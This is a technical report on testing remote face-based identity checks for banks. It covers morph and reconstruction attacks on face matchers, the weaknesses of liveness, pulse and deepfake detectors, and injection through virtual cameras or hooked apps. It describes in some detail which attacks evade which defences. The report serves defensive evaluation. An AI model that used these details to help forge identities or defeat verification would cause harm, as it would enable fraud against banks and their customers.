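The simplest defence is to return only "accept" or "reject". This doesn't affect customers, and it limits outsiders to weaker attacks such as master faces, but employees and developers who can read the raw scores could still carry out the reconstruction. A more thorough defence is to use a matcher whose embeddings are arranged differently from those of public models. One such design cut the attack's success rate to 0.13% at an FMR of 1 in a million, but another cut it only to 41%. The bank would have to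 replace its matcher and recalculate every stored embedding. Kim and colleagues kept the attacker's model fixed in this test, so an attacker who found a model more similar to the bank's might do better.

Stolen embeddings are also dangerous, because attackers can rebuild a face from them. Kim and colleagues list several earlier attacks that did this, with success rates of 94% to 98% at a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 1,000 and, in one case, 73% at an FMR of 1 in 10,000. A database of embeddings therefore needs the same protection as a database of photos.

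### Morphs

In a morph attack, two people blend their photos, and one of them applies for a passport with the blended picture. The passport office issues a genuine document, which the other person can then use to open a bank account. The passport passes the document check, and that person's live selfie matches the portrait. The attackers need free software, an accomplice with a clean record, and a passport office that lets applicants supply their own photos.

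NIST's *FATE MORPH*, an ongoing evaluation, measures the share of morphs that match both contributors when each matcher is set to a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. At a workshop in May 2026, NIST's Mei Ngan said that the most accurate matchers are still highly susceptible to morphs. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports that leading developers have greatly reduced their miss rates on ordinary photos over seven years, but their vulnerability to morphs has hardly improved. This is probably because matchers have to tolerate changes in age, lighting and pose, and a morph differs from each contributor no more than photos with such changes differ from each other. Ngan hopes that matchers able to tell twins apart would also reject morphs.

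A newer measure, *Morphing Attack Potential*, records how many photos of each contributor match the morph and on how many matchers. *Arc2Morph* (2026) reports that 99.9% of its morphs, made with a diffusion-based face generator, succeeded on at least one matcher and 98.7% on at least three, using one photo of each contributor. Printing and scanning a morph, as happens with paper applications, doesn't weaken it. In *Printed and Scanned* (2026), the success rate of one type of morph rose from 96.2% to 97.2%, probably because the process smooths away fine flaws and keeps the shape of the face. For the same reason, printed morphs are harder to detect.

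Single-image morph detectors examine only the suspect portrait, while two-image detectors compare it with a trusted photo of the person presenting it. A bank can use a two-image detector because it has a live selfie. One of the leading two-image detectors in NIST's evaluation now catches about 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photos. Single-image detectors still perform poorly on types of morph they weren't trained on. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) reported that nearly all single-image results showed over 88% of morphs missed at the same 1% false-alarm rate. The exception was the University of Bologna's detector, which missed only 5% of morphs made with the university's own method. NIST has since added two diffusion-based morphing methods to its tests. Diffusion morphs lack the visible flaws of older blends and are the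 hardest to detect, according to research described in Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*.

Most alarms would be false when few applicants use morphs. If 10 of 100,000 applicants use them, a detector with these error rates would catch about seven and flag about 1,000 honest people. Ngan suggests running detectors in the background for now and investigating flagged cases afterwards. Sending every flagged portrait to a clerk would do little to separate morphs from genuine portraits, because untrained people in one study accepted about two thirds of evenly blended morphs, and teaching them about morphs improved this by only 10%.

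The most effective remedy is for the issuing office to take the photo itself, as Ngan and Grother advise in *Considerations for Implementing Morph Detection in Operations*. This requires every applicant to visit an office, and a bank can't make a passport authority adopt the practice.

### A test protocol for the matcher

The laboratory should fix the match threshold before it runs any attack and keep it unchanged throughout the test. It should measure the FMR itself, using the same kinds of phones and documents as the service's customers. Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance* reports that few systems in a 2024 forerunner of the Rally had the FMR expected from their setting. For a service that follows NIST's rules, a sensible threshold gives an FMR of 1 in 10,000 or better on lookalike pairs and an FNMR of no more than 1 in 100. If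 the product includes a morph detector, the laboratory should also fix its false-alarm rate in advance, which NIST sets at 0.3%.

| Attack | What the laboratory's attacker has | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Lookalikes | A choice of documents from people of similar age, sex and ethnicity | FMR, next to the FMR for random pairs |
| Master faces | The same commercial matcher, if anyone can buy it | Share of accounts matched after 5, 10 and 30 tries |
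| Altered images | A photo of the victim and several public models; in a second run, the product's own model | Success for each method, next to the success of the unaltered photos |
| Reconstructed faces | 100 scores, if any outsider or employee can read them; in a second run, a stolen embedding | Success by number of scores |
| Morphs | Several morphing methods, at least one diffusion-based, both digital and printed | Share matching both contributors; share the detector misses |

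The laboratory should report every success rate with the number of attempts, the threshold and the FNMR at that threshold. It should also state which models it used to make the images and whether its attacker knew about the defences, since images made with a poorly chosen model can transfer poorly to the matcher and make a weak one look strong. Images that the system fails to process should go in a separate column, because they didn't match but could get through after a software update that improves cropping.

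If the developer adds a defence after the first round, the laboratory has to repeat both the attacks and the tests with genuine users. Adversarial training, for example, changes the embeddings, so the old threshold may no longer give the same FMR.

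## Testing whether the face is live and real

The liveness check has to catch the fakes that a face matcher accepts. It judges the content of the picture, regardless of whether the fake arrived through the camera or by injection. Researchers separate physical fakes (prints, screen replays and 3D masks) from digital forgeries. *UniAttackData Unified Physical-Digital Attack Detection Challenge* (2025) describes a competition held that year to build a single model that detects both. US government tests of commercial products have mostly used physical fakes, while the evidence on deepfakes comes mainly from academic studies of open detectors. A good result in one kind of test is weak evidence of how well a detector would do in the other.

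A *passive* check analyses a photo or video without asking the customer to do anything. An *active* check asks for a movement, or changes the colour of the screen, and looks for the right response. Because a real-time face swap keeps the attacker's own movements and lighting, much of what these checks look for really is in the video:

| Check | What it looks for | What an injected real-time swap does |
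|---|---|---|
| Texture | Paper grain, screen patterns, glare | Contains no paper or screen |
| Depth | The shape of a real head | Follows the shape and movement of the attacker's head |
| Pulse | Slight colour changes as blood flows through the skin | Can keep the attacker's pulse |
| Generator traces | Blending seams and patterns left by the software | Leaves traces, but they differ between programs |
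| Head turn or expression | The requested movement | Copies the attacker's movement, sometimes with visible errors |
| Covering the face | A hand in front of the face | Smears the hand in some programs but not in others |
| Coloured light | The screen's colours reflected from the skin | May keep the reflection from the attacker's face |

Checking only that the requested movement took place is not enough. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, cite earlier research that got past commercial services that relied on such checks. In a small test in *Addressing Deepfake Issue in Selfie banking through camera based authentication* (2025), a deepfake passed a check for blinking and eye movements that the researchers had written themselves.

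The coloured-light challenge has a sound physical basis. *Turn Your Face Into An Attack Surface* (2026), a study of privacy in video calls, found that a webcam can pick up the reflection of a coloured area covering a sixteenth of the screen. But the light also falls on an attacker sitting in front of the screen, so the challenge probably works better against prerecorded video or an animated photo than against a live face swap.

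### Pulse detectors

Remote photoplethysmography (rPPG) measures a person's pulse from video. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, recommends it for detecting deepfakes because diffusion models often fail to preserve the pulse signal. More recent experiments cast doubt on this advice.

Researchers usually score such detectors by *AUC* (area under the curve), the chance that the detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine video. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *Pulse or Provenance?* (Harraq, November 2026) tested simple colour-based pulse detectors on videos that animate a single photo. These videos have no original footage to inherit a pulse from, so a pulse detector should do well on them, and the AUC was 0.998.

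The same method scored 0.998 on the background, where there is no skin. A specialised pulse extractor did worse, at 0.869. Most of the useful information lay at frequencies above the range of human heart rates, and adding an artificial pulse to the fakes made only 2.5% of them pass. The detectors were mostly detecting flicker between frames. When Harraq filtered the fastest flicker out of the colour signal, 97% of the fakes passed.

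The specialised extractor scored 0.509 on face swaps, hardly better than guessing. Harraq cites earlier work showing that a swap can inherit the pulse of the person in the original video, who in a live attack is the attacker.

After training on one collection of videos, the detectors also labelled more than 99% of the genuine videos in another collection as fake. A bank's customers may use phones and apps that are missing from the developer's training data, so a laboratory should test a detector on genuine videos from new sources before trusting a high AUC.

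Combining pulse with other signals may help. In *Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues*, Yang, Ouzar and Boubchir (2026) combined pulse with facial behaviour and reached an AUC of 0.86 on a public set of face swaps, but only after training part of the detector on that set. *PulseGuard* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.567 to 0.863 on generators withheld from training one at a time.

Such results can look much better when training and test data overlap. When Harraq trained a weak detector on the same genuine videos later used to test it, its AUC on withheld generators was 0.929. The AUC fell to 0.634 when the test used new people.

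### Deepfake detectors and new generators

Detectors that look for generator traces have a similar problem, because each generator leaves different traces. Older face swaps paste a generated face into a real frame, which leaves a seam. Many newer generators produce the whole frame, so they don't leave that seam.

Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2026), in *TwinD*, measured how much this matters. They ran 15 existing detectors and their own, TwinD, on 19 datasets released between 2019 and 2026. Ten of the datasets contain only pasted faces and five contain only fully generated frames. The table gives the best average AUC in each group:

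| Detectors | Pasted faces | Fully generated frames |
|---|---|---|
| Nine earlier face deepfake detectors | 0.962 | 0.781 |
| Six detectors of AI-generated images in general | 0.714 | 0.738 |
| TwinD | 0.981 | 0.956 |

TwinD's training data explain most of its advantage. Many recent generators work on a compressed version of the picture, and decoding it back into pixels leaves traces. Yermakov and colleagues compressed and decoded real frames, then restored some of the original pixels, so that the detector learned these traces even where they covered only part of the picture. They also blended altered copies of real frames into the originals to imitate seams. They trained the detector on each fake together with its original, so that the manipulation was the only difference.

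TwinD's AUC on fully generated video fell by about 0.18 without the decoded frames. With them, it scored at least 0.888 on each of 17 generators that were not in its training data, including four closed-source commercial ones. This is good evidence that a detector can generalise when its training targets a step that many generators share.

A detector with an AUC of 0.956 still makes far too many errors to be usable. If the scores of genuine and fake videos follow bell curves of equal width, it misses about 30% of fakes when it wrongly rejects 3% of genuine users. At the same rejection rate, a detector with an AUC of 0.781 misses about 78%. Real scores will differ from this model, so a laboratory should ask for the APCER at the service's own threshold.

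Other tests show how much detection results depend on the choice of training data and fakes. *Scalable Face Security Vision Foundation Model for Deepfake, Diffusion, and Spoofing Detection* (2025) describes detectors trained on one early face-swap method and tested on images from 13 diffusion models. Most of the general-purpose models in that comparison failed to generalize to the diffusion images. In *FairTalking-Bench* (2026), detectors trained on one generator did much worse on seven others, and most had more trouble with flow-matching generators than with diffusion models.

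New face-swap programs seem to be less of a problem. A detector described in *Can a World Model Predict a Deepfake Video?* (2026) averaged 0.955 on eight swap programs absent from its training data. However, *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (2026) found that swaps that regenerate the face and background together were the hardest to detect. Strong light from above or below also made detection much worse, and a bank has little control over the lighting in a customer's home.

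Noise and reduced resolution worsen TwinD's performance more than that of the earlier detectors, probably because they hide the fine traces the decoder leaves. A laboratory should therefore send its fakes through the same app and compression as real selfies.

None of these results covers an attacker who adapts to the detector. Many studies of such attacks assume that the attacker has the detector's code, which *MS-GAGA* (2025) calls unrealistic for a deployed service. *TIGA* (2026) describes an attack that doesn't need the code. It learns from the service's responses and from other detectors the attacker has, and it adjusts the face while a diffusion model is generating it. The attack evaded specialised detectors and kept working after common image processing. A test that uses only ready-made deepfakes can't measure this risk, so the laboratory also needs to give an attacker a realistic number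 of tries and the same feedback a customer sees.

### Gesture challenges against live face swaps

In October 2026, Firc and colleagues published the most direct test of active challenges against live swaps. Six volunteers recorded 108 sessions, 36 as themselves and 72 while impersonating other people, across 24 identities. Half of the attacks used a program with a model trained in advance for each victim, and half used a program that needs only a few photos.

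Each session began with two seconds of sitting still, followed by five to nine random actions. A passive detector that had not been trained on either program's output scored the video. Its AUC was 0.878 for the still part and 0.988 for the average over the actions. Under the bell-curve model, that increase in AUC would reduce missed attacks from about 59% to 9% at a BPCER of 3%.

Some of this gain may have nothing to do with movement. The active part was longer, and averaging over more video makes a detector's score more stable. The study had no sessions in which people sat still for the same length of time, so it can't separate the two effects. The results for individual actions were less impressive:

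| Action | AUC, program with a trained model | AUC, program using photos |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changing expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turning or leaning the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covering part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Combining two actions | 0.932 | 0.867 |

Head movements improved detection most consistently, while expressions helped little. With only six volunteers, most of these differences could be due to chance. Covering the face made the photo-based program harder to detect than sitting still did, and this was the only difference whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

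That program had a component that excludes hands in front of the face from the swap. This probably explains the result, although the researchers did not test the program without it. Covering the face had worked well against older programs, but a service that adopted the challenge on that evidence would now be asking customers to make a gesture that could help an attacker.

Response time gave a second, weaker signal. Genuine users took a median of 3.1 seconds to complete an action, while people using the two swap programs took 4.0 and 3.6 seconds. All six volunteers were 0.2 to 1.6 seconds slower when they used a swap. Response time alone gave an AUC of 0.732 per session. It worked best when people covered their faces (0.800 per action), the gesture for which picture evidence was weakest.

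Part of the delay came from generating the swap and sending it through a virtual camera, so a faster computer would probably shorten the delay. *When AI Meets Wall Street* recommends strict time limits for challenges, but a limit that catches most swaps would also reject many customers who respond slowly. Firc and colleagues instead suggest calibrating response time for each service and using it as additional evidence. They excluded sessions that timed out and did not record how many, so the true difference in speed could be larger or smaller.

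The complete prototype, which combined the detector with checks that the user had performed each action, let through 2 of 72 attacks and rejected 4 of 36 genuine sessions. That rejection rate (BPCER) of 11.1% is high for a bank, and the test conditions were easy, with daylight, a fixed webcam and volunteers sitting close to the camera.

### The Rally's liveness results

The liveness track of the DHS Rally tested many more products, but against physical fakes. It tested six active and 12 passive systems, using 645 volunteers and three phone models. Paravision (2026) describes three classes of attack: prints and screen replays; masks and cut-out photos; and fakes that need special hardware or more money.

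The results varied widely. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, three of the six active systems met at least the minimum standard for APCER, but only one of the 12 passive systems did. Eight passive systems met the minimum standard for BPCER, compared with two active ones. Only two systems of the 18 met every minimum standard, Idemia's active system and Paravision's passive one:

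| System | Category | APCER | BPCER | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identy.io | Active | 0% | 6% | 18.1 s for the whole transaction |
| Idemia | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23 s for the whole transaction |
| Paravision | Passive | 1.7% | About 0.5% | 2.3 s of processing |

Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that Identy.io's system was the only one that accepted no attacks, but it narrowly exceeded the 5% limit for BPCER, the rate at which real users are wrongly classified as attacks. Paravision says its passive system was about ten times faster than the best active one. That comparison is misleading because DHS timed the full capture for active systems but only the processing of an existing sample for passive ones.

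The verification company Incode explains that the published APCER is the error rate for the worst attack type in the worst class. The second-best passive system had an APCER of roughly 14%, about eight times Paravision's, but it could have had that rate even if it stopped every other kind of fake.

The most sophisticated fakes are not always the hardest to detect. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* describes a passive system from the company Aware that stopped every attack in the most sophisticated class but still exceeded the limit on the share of attacks wrongly accepted as genuine (APCER), so it must have accepted some simpler attacks.

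Accounts of the Rally differ on whether it tested deepfake detection. An Incode announcement says that it did, and that it also tested resistance to injection. The DHS statement in Biometric Update's *Remote Identity Validation Rally enters biometric PAD phase* mentions photographs, displays, masks and "other techniques". Neither Paravision's list of attack classes nor Incode's description of the liveness track includes deepfakes or injection. Some of the screen replays could have shown generated video, but none of these accounts gives an error rate for deepfakes. Identy.io's 0% attack acceptance rate is therefore a result for physical fakes. The company treats injection as a separate threat in *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026).

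The Rally was also harder to pass than common commercial certification. iBeta, a laboratory that many vendors use, requires an APCER of 0% but often allows a BPCER of up to 15%, according to Paravision's *Making Sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a World of iBeta*. Identy.io reports that its technology rejected no genuine users in two levels of iBeta's tests. In the Rally, it rejected 3.4% of them on Android phones and about 6% on iPhones.

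### Honest users in poor conditions

Genuine users are harder to recognise in a dark room or without someone to help them take the picture. In the DHS-funded study *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in nine commercial passive systems. They photographed 634 volunteers on three phone models and counted a system as successful if its BPCER, the rate at which it wrongly rejects genuine users as attacks, stayed below 3% on every phone. The vendors had set their systems to reject about 1% of genuine users.

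| Conditions | Systems below 3% BPCER on every phone | Average BPCER |
|---|---|---|
| Office light, with staff guiding the user | 7 of 9 (78%) | 4% |
| Automatic capture in good light | 4 of 9 (44%) | 8% |
| Low light, with staff guiding the user | 1 of 9 (11%) | 14% |

A statistical model of the results estimated a typical system's BPCER at 1.4% in office light, 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in low light. Some systems did far worse. One rejected nobody in office light, but in low light it rejected 66% of iPhone users and 4% of Samsung users. The study did not test automatic capture in low light, which a customer applying at home in the evening would face and which is probably worse than either condition alone.

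Howard and colleagues tested no attacks, but they warn that these rejections can lead operators to weaken security. Most people who use an identity check are honest, so the operator hears their complaints long before it learns of any fraud the check missed. The easiest response is to lower the detector's threshold.

Suppose a detector misses 3% of attacks at the threshold where it rejects 1.4% of genuine users in office light and 5.4% in low light. If the operator lowers the threshold until it rejects only 1.4% of genuine users in low light, then under the bell-curve model the detector will miss about 10% of attacks made in office light. Using the lower threshold only in low light doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can dim the lights too.

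A threshold that stops attacks in a bright laboratory can reject genuine users at home, and if the service changes it to let them in, the APCER measured in the laboratory no longer applies. The service should set one threshold for the conditions its customers face, then test both attacks and genuine users at that threshold. It can also ask customers to turn on a light before it takes the selfie. If the detector still rejects too many genuine users, the service needs a better one.

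The choice of products matters even more once the service combines them. *A 'Real' Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026), by the test laboratory SAIC, cites a DHS analysis of 3,024 combinations of liveness, face-matching and document checks. The median combination accepted only 46% of genuine users, and fewer than 1% met the targets for both security and ease of use.

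### Choosing between active and passive checks

Active systems did better against attacks in the Rally, but this may be because they controlled how the phone took the picture, not because they asked users to make gestures. Identy.io entered the active category because DHS tested its complete capture process with live users, yet the company says its check is entirely passive and asks for no movements. Controlling capture also matters for detecting virtual cameras, which is a separate check from judging the face.

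Gestures have a clearer drawback, because the active systems that require them wrongly rejected 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of older people in the Rally's 2024 forerunner, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. The median active system accepted 85% of genuine users, while the median passive system made no errors with them. The comparison somewhat favours passive systems, because DHS tested the two groups by different methods, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*. Both groups included systems that stopped every attack.

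A strong passive system is probably the better choice against prints, screens and masks, since the best ones match active systems on security and reject fewer customers. The case for a challenge is stronger against live face swaps, but the evidence comes from six volunteers and two programs. A bank could reasonably run a passive detector on every selfie and add a short, random head turn for riskier applications, with the detector analysing the video of the turn. The bank shouldn't treat the completed turn as proof that the face is real.

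Before requiring the head turn, the bank should compare it with an equally long video of the same people sitting still, using current face-swap programs and the same detector. The test should include older people, ordinary phones and dim rooms. If the detector catches just as many swaps in the still videos while wrongly rejecting the same share of real users (the BPCER), the bank can drop the head turn.

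## Checking that the media came from a real camera or microphone

A forgery detector has to keep up with every new generator. A service can also check where a video came from, because a deepfake that no camera recorded should fail that check however realistic it looks. Injection attack detection (IAD) includes detecting both the replaced data stream and the forged media in it. Deepfake detectors can look for forged media, but detecting a replaced stream requires tools that examine the device instead of the face.

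### Two ways to replace the data

An injection attack has two parts. The *injection method* is how the attacker replaces the data, and the *injection instrument* is the forged or replayed media that takes its place. The draft standard ISO/IEC 25456 and Carta sort the methods into two groups.

In the first family, the attacker gives the bank's app or web page a false capture device: software that plays a video, a simulated phone running on a computer, or hardware that feeds in a video signal. In the second family, a real camera records the scene, but the attacker swaps the data before it reaches the software that analyses it. The swap can happen inside the app, where the attacker intercepts the function that fetches the pictures (*hooking*), or on the connection to the server. Both families also work for sound. For example, a virtual microphone can play a cloned voice.

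Neither family of attack requires breaking into the bank. The customer supplies the phone or computer, and the bank can't tell in advance which customers are forgers. A forger controls their own device, so they can change the result of any check that runs on it. Encrypting the connection doesn't solve this, because the forged video can enter before the app encrypts anything. CEN/TS 18099, a technical specification that the European standards body CEN published in November 2024, acknowledges that an app has no sure way to verify that its data came from the trusted camera. It therefore recommends defences against both the method and the instrument.

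The main defences against injection methods differ in what they trust:

| Defence | What it trusts | What can get past it | Honest users it may refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual-camera detection | The browser's or phone's answers about the camera | Software that imitates a real camera's answers; data swapped after capture | People with unusual cameras or browsers |
| Emulator and tampering checks | The app's own code on the user's phone | Tools that hide the changes from the app | People who have modified their phones for other reasons |
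| Device attestation | A key in the phone's hardware, and the phone's maker | A fake shown to the genuine camera; a stolen key | People with old phones, alternative operating systems or only a computer |
| Signed capture | A key in or close to the camera | A fake shown to the genuine camera; a stolen key | Anyone whose camera cannot sign |
| Motion consistency | The phone's motion sensors | A modified phone held in the hand; forged sensor data | People who prop up the phone or use a computer |

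### Virtual cameras and modified phones

Most of the injection attacks that Persona caught used virtual cameras, so detecting these is the obvious first step. Checking the camera's name isn't enough to detect them. In *Virtual camera detection*, Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025) collected 2,812 browser sessions that used virtual cameras, and in about three quarters of them the name did not identify the software.

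Their detector tests how the camera behaves and doesn't rely on its name. The web page requests a series of frame sizes and frame rates, including some that no normal camera offers. It records what the browser reports, what the camera delivers and how long each change takes. A physical camera has to adjust its hardware, which usually causes a delay. A virtual camera makes the change in software, and sometimes reports a change it hasn't made. In one pair of example sessions, the physical camera's slowest change took over 100 times as long as the virtual camera's slowest. No single sign works for every camera and browser, so a machine-learning model combines several.

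The researchers also had 30,000 genuine sessions. They trained the model on 60% of the data, validated it on 20% and tested it on the remaining 20%, or about 6,000 genuine sessions and 562 attacks.

| Attacks missed (APCER) | Number missed, of about 562 | Genuine users rejected (BPCER) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 56 | 14.6% |
| 1% | About 6 | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | Fewer than 1 | 91.7% |

The last row is of little use to a bank, since 0.1% of 562 attacks is about half an attack. The first row is more reliable, but the result is poor. A bank that wants to reject only 3% of genuine users would miss more than 10% of the attacks, and this study does not show how many more.

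Kurmankhojayev and colleagues suggest using the detector at the loose setting and relying on liveness detection and other layers to catch the remaining attacks. That is reasonable if a flagged customer only has to take another check. If the service refuses everyone it flags, about one honest user in seven can't open an account. The researchers say training on a larger dataset noticeably improved performance, so a commercial detector trained on more data may do considerably better, but they give no figures.

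The errors could also be more common for some users than others. Genuine sessions outnumber attacks by more than ten to one overall, but Firefox accounts for 512 attacks and only 408 genuine sessions, and Linux for 225 attacks and nine genuine sessions. The model doesn't receive the name of the browser or operating system, but both affect how a camera responds, so it may have learned to flag genuine users of Firefox or Linux as attackers. The study reports no error rates by browser, and a bank should measure these before it uses such a detector.

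The data also contain 1,221 attack sessions labelled as Android or iOS. An example in the ISO/IEC draft states that software virtual cameras don't work on smartphones, because the operating system gives priority to the built-in camera. The attackers may have used modified phones, or computers posing as phones. In either case, a service shouldn't skip the check just because the browser reports that it is running on a phone.

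The detector covers only virtual cameras, so an attacker who swaps the data after a genuine camera has answered the page's requests would pass. An attacker could also forge the answers, though the researchers think the skill and effort required would probably outweigh the benefit. Their reasoning may hold for a sign-up bonus but is less convincing for a $20,000 loan.

A phone app can run more checks than a web page can. It can check whether it is running on an emulator, whether the phone's built-in restrictions have been removed and whether its own code has been changed. It can also make its code hard to reverse-engineer, which the ISO/IEC draft describes as a way to waste the attacker's time. An app can also test the camera. In an example from CEN/TS 18099, the service tells the camera to change focus in a set pattern and looks for the changes in the video. The user doesn't have to do anything,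 but the developer needs more control over the camera than a web page normally gets.

### Device attestation and signed capture

Attestation takes its evidence from a part of the phone that the attacker can't easily change. The manufacturer puts a secret key into protected hardware. When the customer starts a check, the bank sends a random number, and the hardware signs a statement that contains this number and describes the state of the operating system, and often the app. The bank verifies the signature using the manufacturer's certificate. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old statement.

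If the operating system and the app are both genuine, the bank can infer that the app's video probably came from the phone's own camera. That inference fails if the operating system has a flaw, or if an attacker has stolen a key or built a false camera into the hardware. The ISO/IEC draft lists a custom-made hardware camera as very expensive or hard-to-get equipment, so attackers are more likely to use one against a valuable target than for bulk fraud.

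In signed capture, the camera, or protected hardware close to it, signs the images themselves, and any later change makes the signature invalid. The bank then has to trust only the signing hardware and whatever lies between it and the lens. Ordinary compression and cropping also change the image, so they must happen before signing, or the service must have a way to account for them.

Even a perfect signature proves only that a camera recorded the picture, so a forger can still play the deepfake on a screen in front of an attested phone. This turns an injection attack back into a presentation attack, which lowers the image quality and gives the liveness detector a chance to detect the screen. Attestation is therefore most useful with a liveness detector that has done well against screens, such as the best ones in the DHS Rally.

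The main drawback is that some honest users have devices that can't provide the proof, including people with older phones, people who have replaced the operating system for privacy reasons, and many who use a browser on a computer. The rules by Temoshok and colleagues require services to assess biometric performance on the kinds of device they expect users to have, and to document how they handle failed checks. The rules also recommend *trusted referees*, trained staff who help applicants who can't complete the normal process, and mention people with limited access to computing devices as one group who may need them.

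The alternative route for customers without attestation also needs protection. If they can use the web page instead, a forger can avoid the attested app by claiming to have an old phone. A bank could send these applicants to a branch or a supervised video call, or limit what a new account can do until the bank has better evidence.

### Motion sensors during the selfie

Someone who takes a selfie raises the phone, holds it fairly still and lowers it again, whereas playing a video into an emulator involves no such movement. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks*, from May 2026, tested whether this difference can expose an attack with no extra steps for the user.

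Thirty people took 375 selfies in a modified version of a commercial identity-check app that recorded the phone's motion 50 times a second. The researchers trained the detectors only on genuine selfies and set each threshold to reject about 1% of them. They tested the detectors on people who were not in the training data and on three kinds of simulated attack. In six recordings, the phone lay on a table or stood in a mount and filmed a face on another device. In 11, someone held the phone and filmed a screen. The other 18 were genuine recordings in which the researchers shifted the moment of capture by 1.5 to 3 seconds, to imitate a video that is out of sync with the phone's movement.

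The two most useful detectors, ROCKAD and QUANT+3-NN, both used only the accelerometer:

| | ROCKAD | QUANT+3-NN |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine selfies rejected | 0% | 2.4% |
| Stationary phone accepted | 0% | 0% |
| Handheld phone accepted | 63.6% | 18.2% |
| Time-shifted recording accepted | 67.8% | 77.8% |

The 18.2% is two of 11 recordings, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. The study also reports an average acceptance rate of 32% for QUANT+3-NN, but this gives the easy stationary case the same weight as the others, even though an attacker who knows about the check will hold the phone rather than leave it stationary.

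The experiment included no injected video. An attacker can hold a modified phone normally while it feeds the app a deepfake, so the motion data will be genuine. The researchers place this attack outside the scope of their method. They also cite earlier researchers who fed false sensor readings to Android apps without removing the phone's restrictions, although some of those methods no longer work.

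The method needs little hardware, since even cheap phones usually have an accelerometer. Adding the gyroscope and magnetometer, which some cheap phones lack, did not consistently improve the detection of attacks. People who rest the phone on a table or in a stand, perhaps because their hands shake, are more likely to trigger false alarms. Every participant sat and used the same phone model, so the study can't show how often this would happen. A service that uses motion should respond to a stationary phone with another check, since refusing outright would exclude these people.

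The best classifier could also tell from the recordings which participant was holding the phone, with an equal error rate of 1.07%, but each person had made all their recordings in one session. It is still unknown whether the phone's motion during a selfie would identify the same customer weeks later on a new phone.

### What NIST requires against injection

Section 3.14 of the identity proofing rules by Temoshok and colleagues applies to both automated checks and live video sessions. It requires sensor controls, analysis of submitted media and protected channels, but only recommends device attestation. It also recommends passive detection of forged media in every kind of capture, and requires services to train staff who run live sessions to notice delays, poor synchronisation or inconsistent skin tone.

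The mandatory sensor controls can all run on the user's own device, where an attacker can interfere with them. The stronger evidence from protected hardware is optional, probably because some users' devices can't provide it, although the rules don't give a reason.

The rules also don't specify how strong the mandatory controls must be. Section 3.14 requires services to measure how many forgeries their image analysis misses, but has no matching requirement for virtual-camera detection. The detector by Kurmankhojayev and colleagues could count as a mandatory control at any of its three settings. A bank that buys a service "compliant with NIST" should therefore ask which controls the service uses and how often each fails.

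### An injection test from start to finish

CEN/TS 18099 and the ISO/IEC draft describe how a laboratory can test these defences. Singal (2026) reports in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS* that European trust services have until the end of 2026 to complete biometric attack tests that include injection attacks.

The CEN specification was published for provisional use, initially for three years, and CEN can later turn it into a full European standard. The ISO/IEC draft, from April 2025, builds on it and shares most of its terms and the early steps of its procedure. The numbers and pass rules below come from the ISO/IEC draft and may change.

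If a bank submits its phone app for testing, the evaluation begins with the security target, which names the threats and the app's defences against them. Under both texts, either the developer or the laboratory can write this document, but the laboratory has to confirm that it covers all existing threats. The bank chooses whether to have the attack detection tested alone or with the face matcher.

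The amount of testing depends on the level:

| ISO/IEC draft, 2025 | Level 1, basic | Level 2, substantial | Level 3, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection methods | None | At least 2 | At least 3 |
| Instrument species | None | At least 10 | At least 15 |
| Time | Developer's own assessment, or 2 to 3 person-days at a laboratory | 25 person-days | At least 30 person-days |
| Attacks the product must withstand | Up to basic | Up to substantial | Up to high |

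Level 1 involves only a statement that the product meets a set of technical requirements, without any attacks. At the higher levels, the laboratory's attacks must include methods and instruments that the security target doesn't list, so the developer can't prepare for every one. The instruments can be replayed recordings, deepfakes made in advance, live face swaps or completely synthetic faces.

The laboratory does not have to try every instrument with every method. At level 2, ten species and two methods make 20 possible combinations, but the draft requires only ten. At level 3, a laboratory could use each of its 15 species once and leave 30 of the 45 combinations untested.

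The app fails if a repeatable attack has a rating at or below the level of the evaluation. Because an app could otherwise pass by rejecting everybody, the laboratory also runs at least 300 transactions with genuine users and compares the rejection rate with the one in the security target. The draft recommends a maximum of 15%.

The time limits restrict what a laboratory can find. The 25 or 30 person-days also cover writing the security target, making the instruments and writing the report. The high-rated app attack in the earlier scoring example took two specialists three months to develop, which is well over 100 person-days. A laboratory working for the minimum time could not repeat that effort without help. The draft allows the developer to help by providing source code or a version of the app with some defences switched off, and the attack's rating takes this help into account.

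Neither text covers presentation attacks, and both recommend testing for them separately. Nor does either text evaluate cryptographic mechanisms such as *secure elements*, the protected chips that can hold a phone's keys. A bank that relies on attestation therefore needs other evidence that the keys are safe. The published CEN/TS 18099 also excludes instruments that the system rejects for poor image quality, but the draft's revised scope no longer lists this exclusion.

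### Passing without a test of the forgery detector

The laboratory must first get some media into the app, starting with the simplest instrument. Under the ISO/IEC draft, if the laboratory can't make any injection method work in the time allowed, it doesn't need to make the other instruments. The app can then pass without its deepfake detector being tested on any injected deepfakes.

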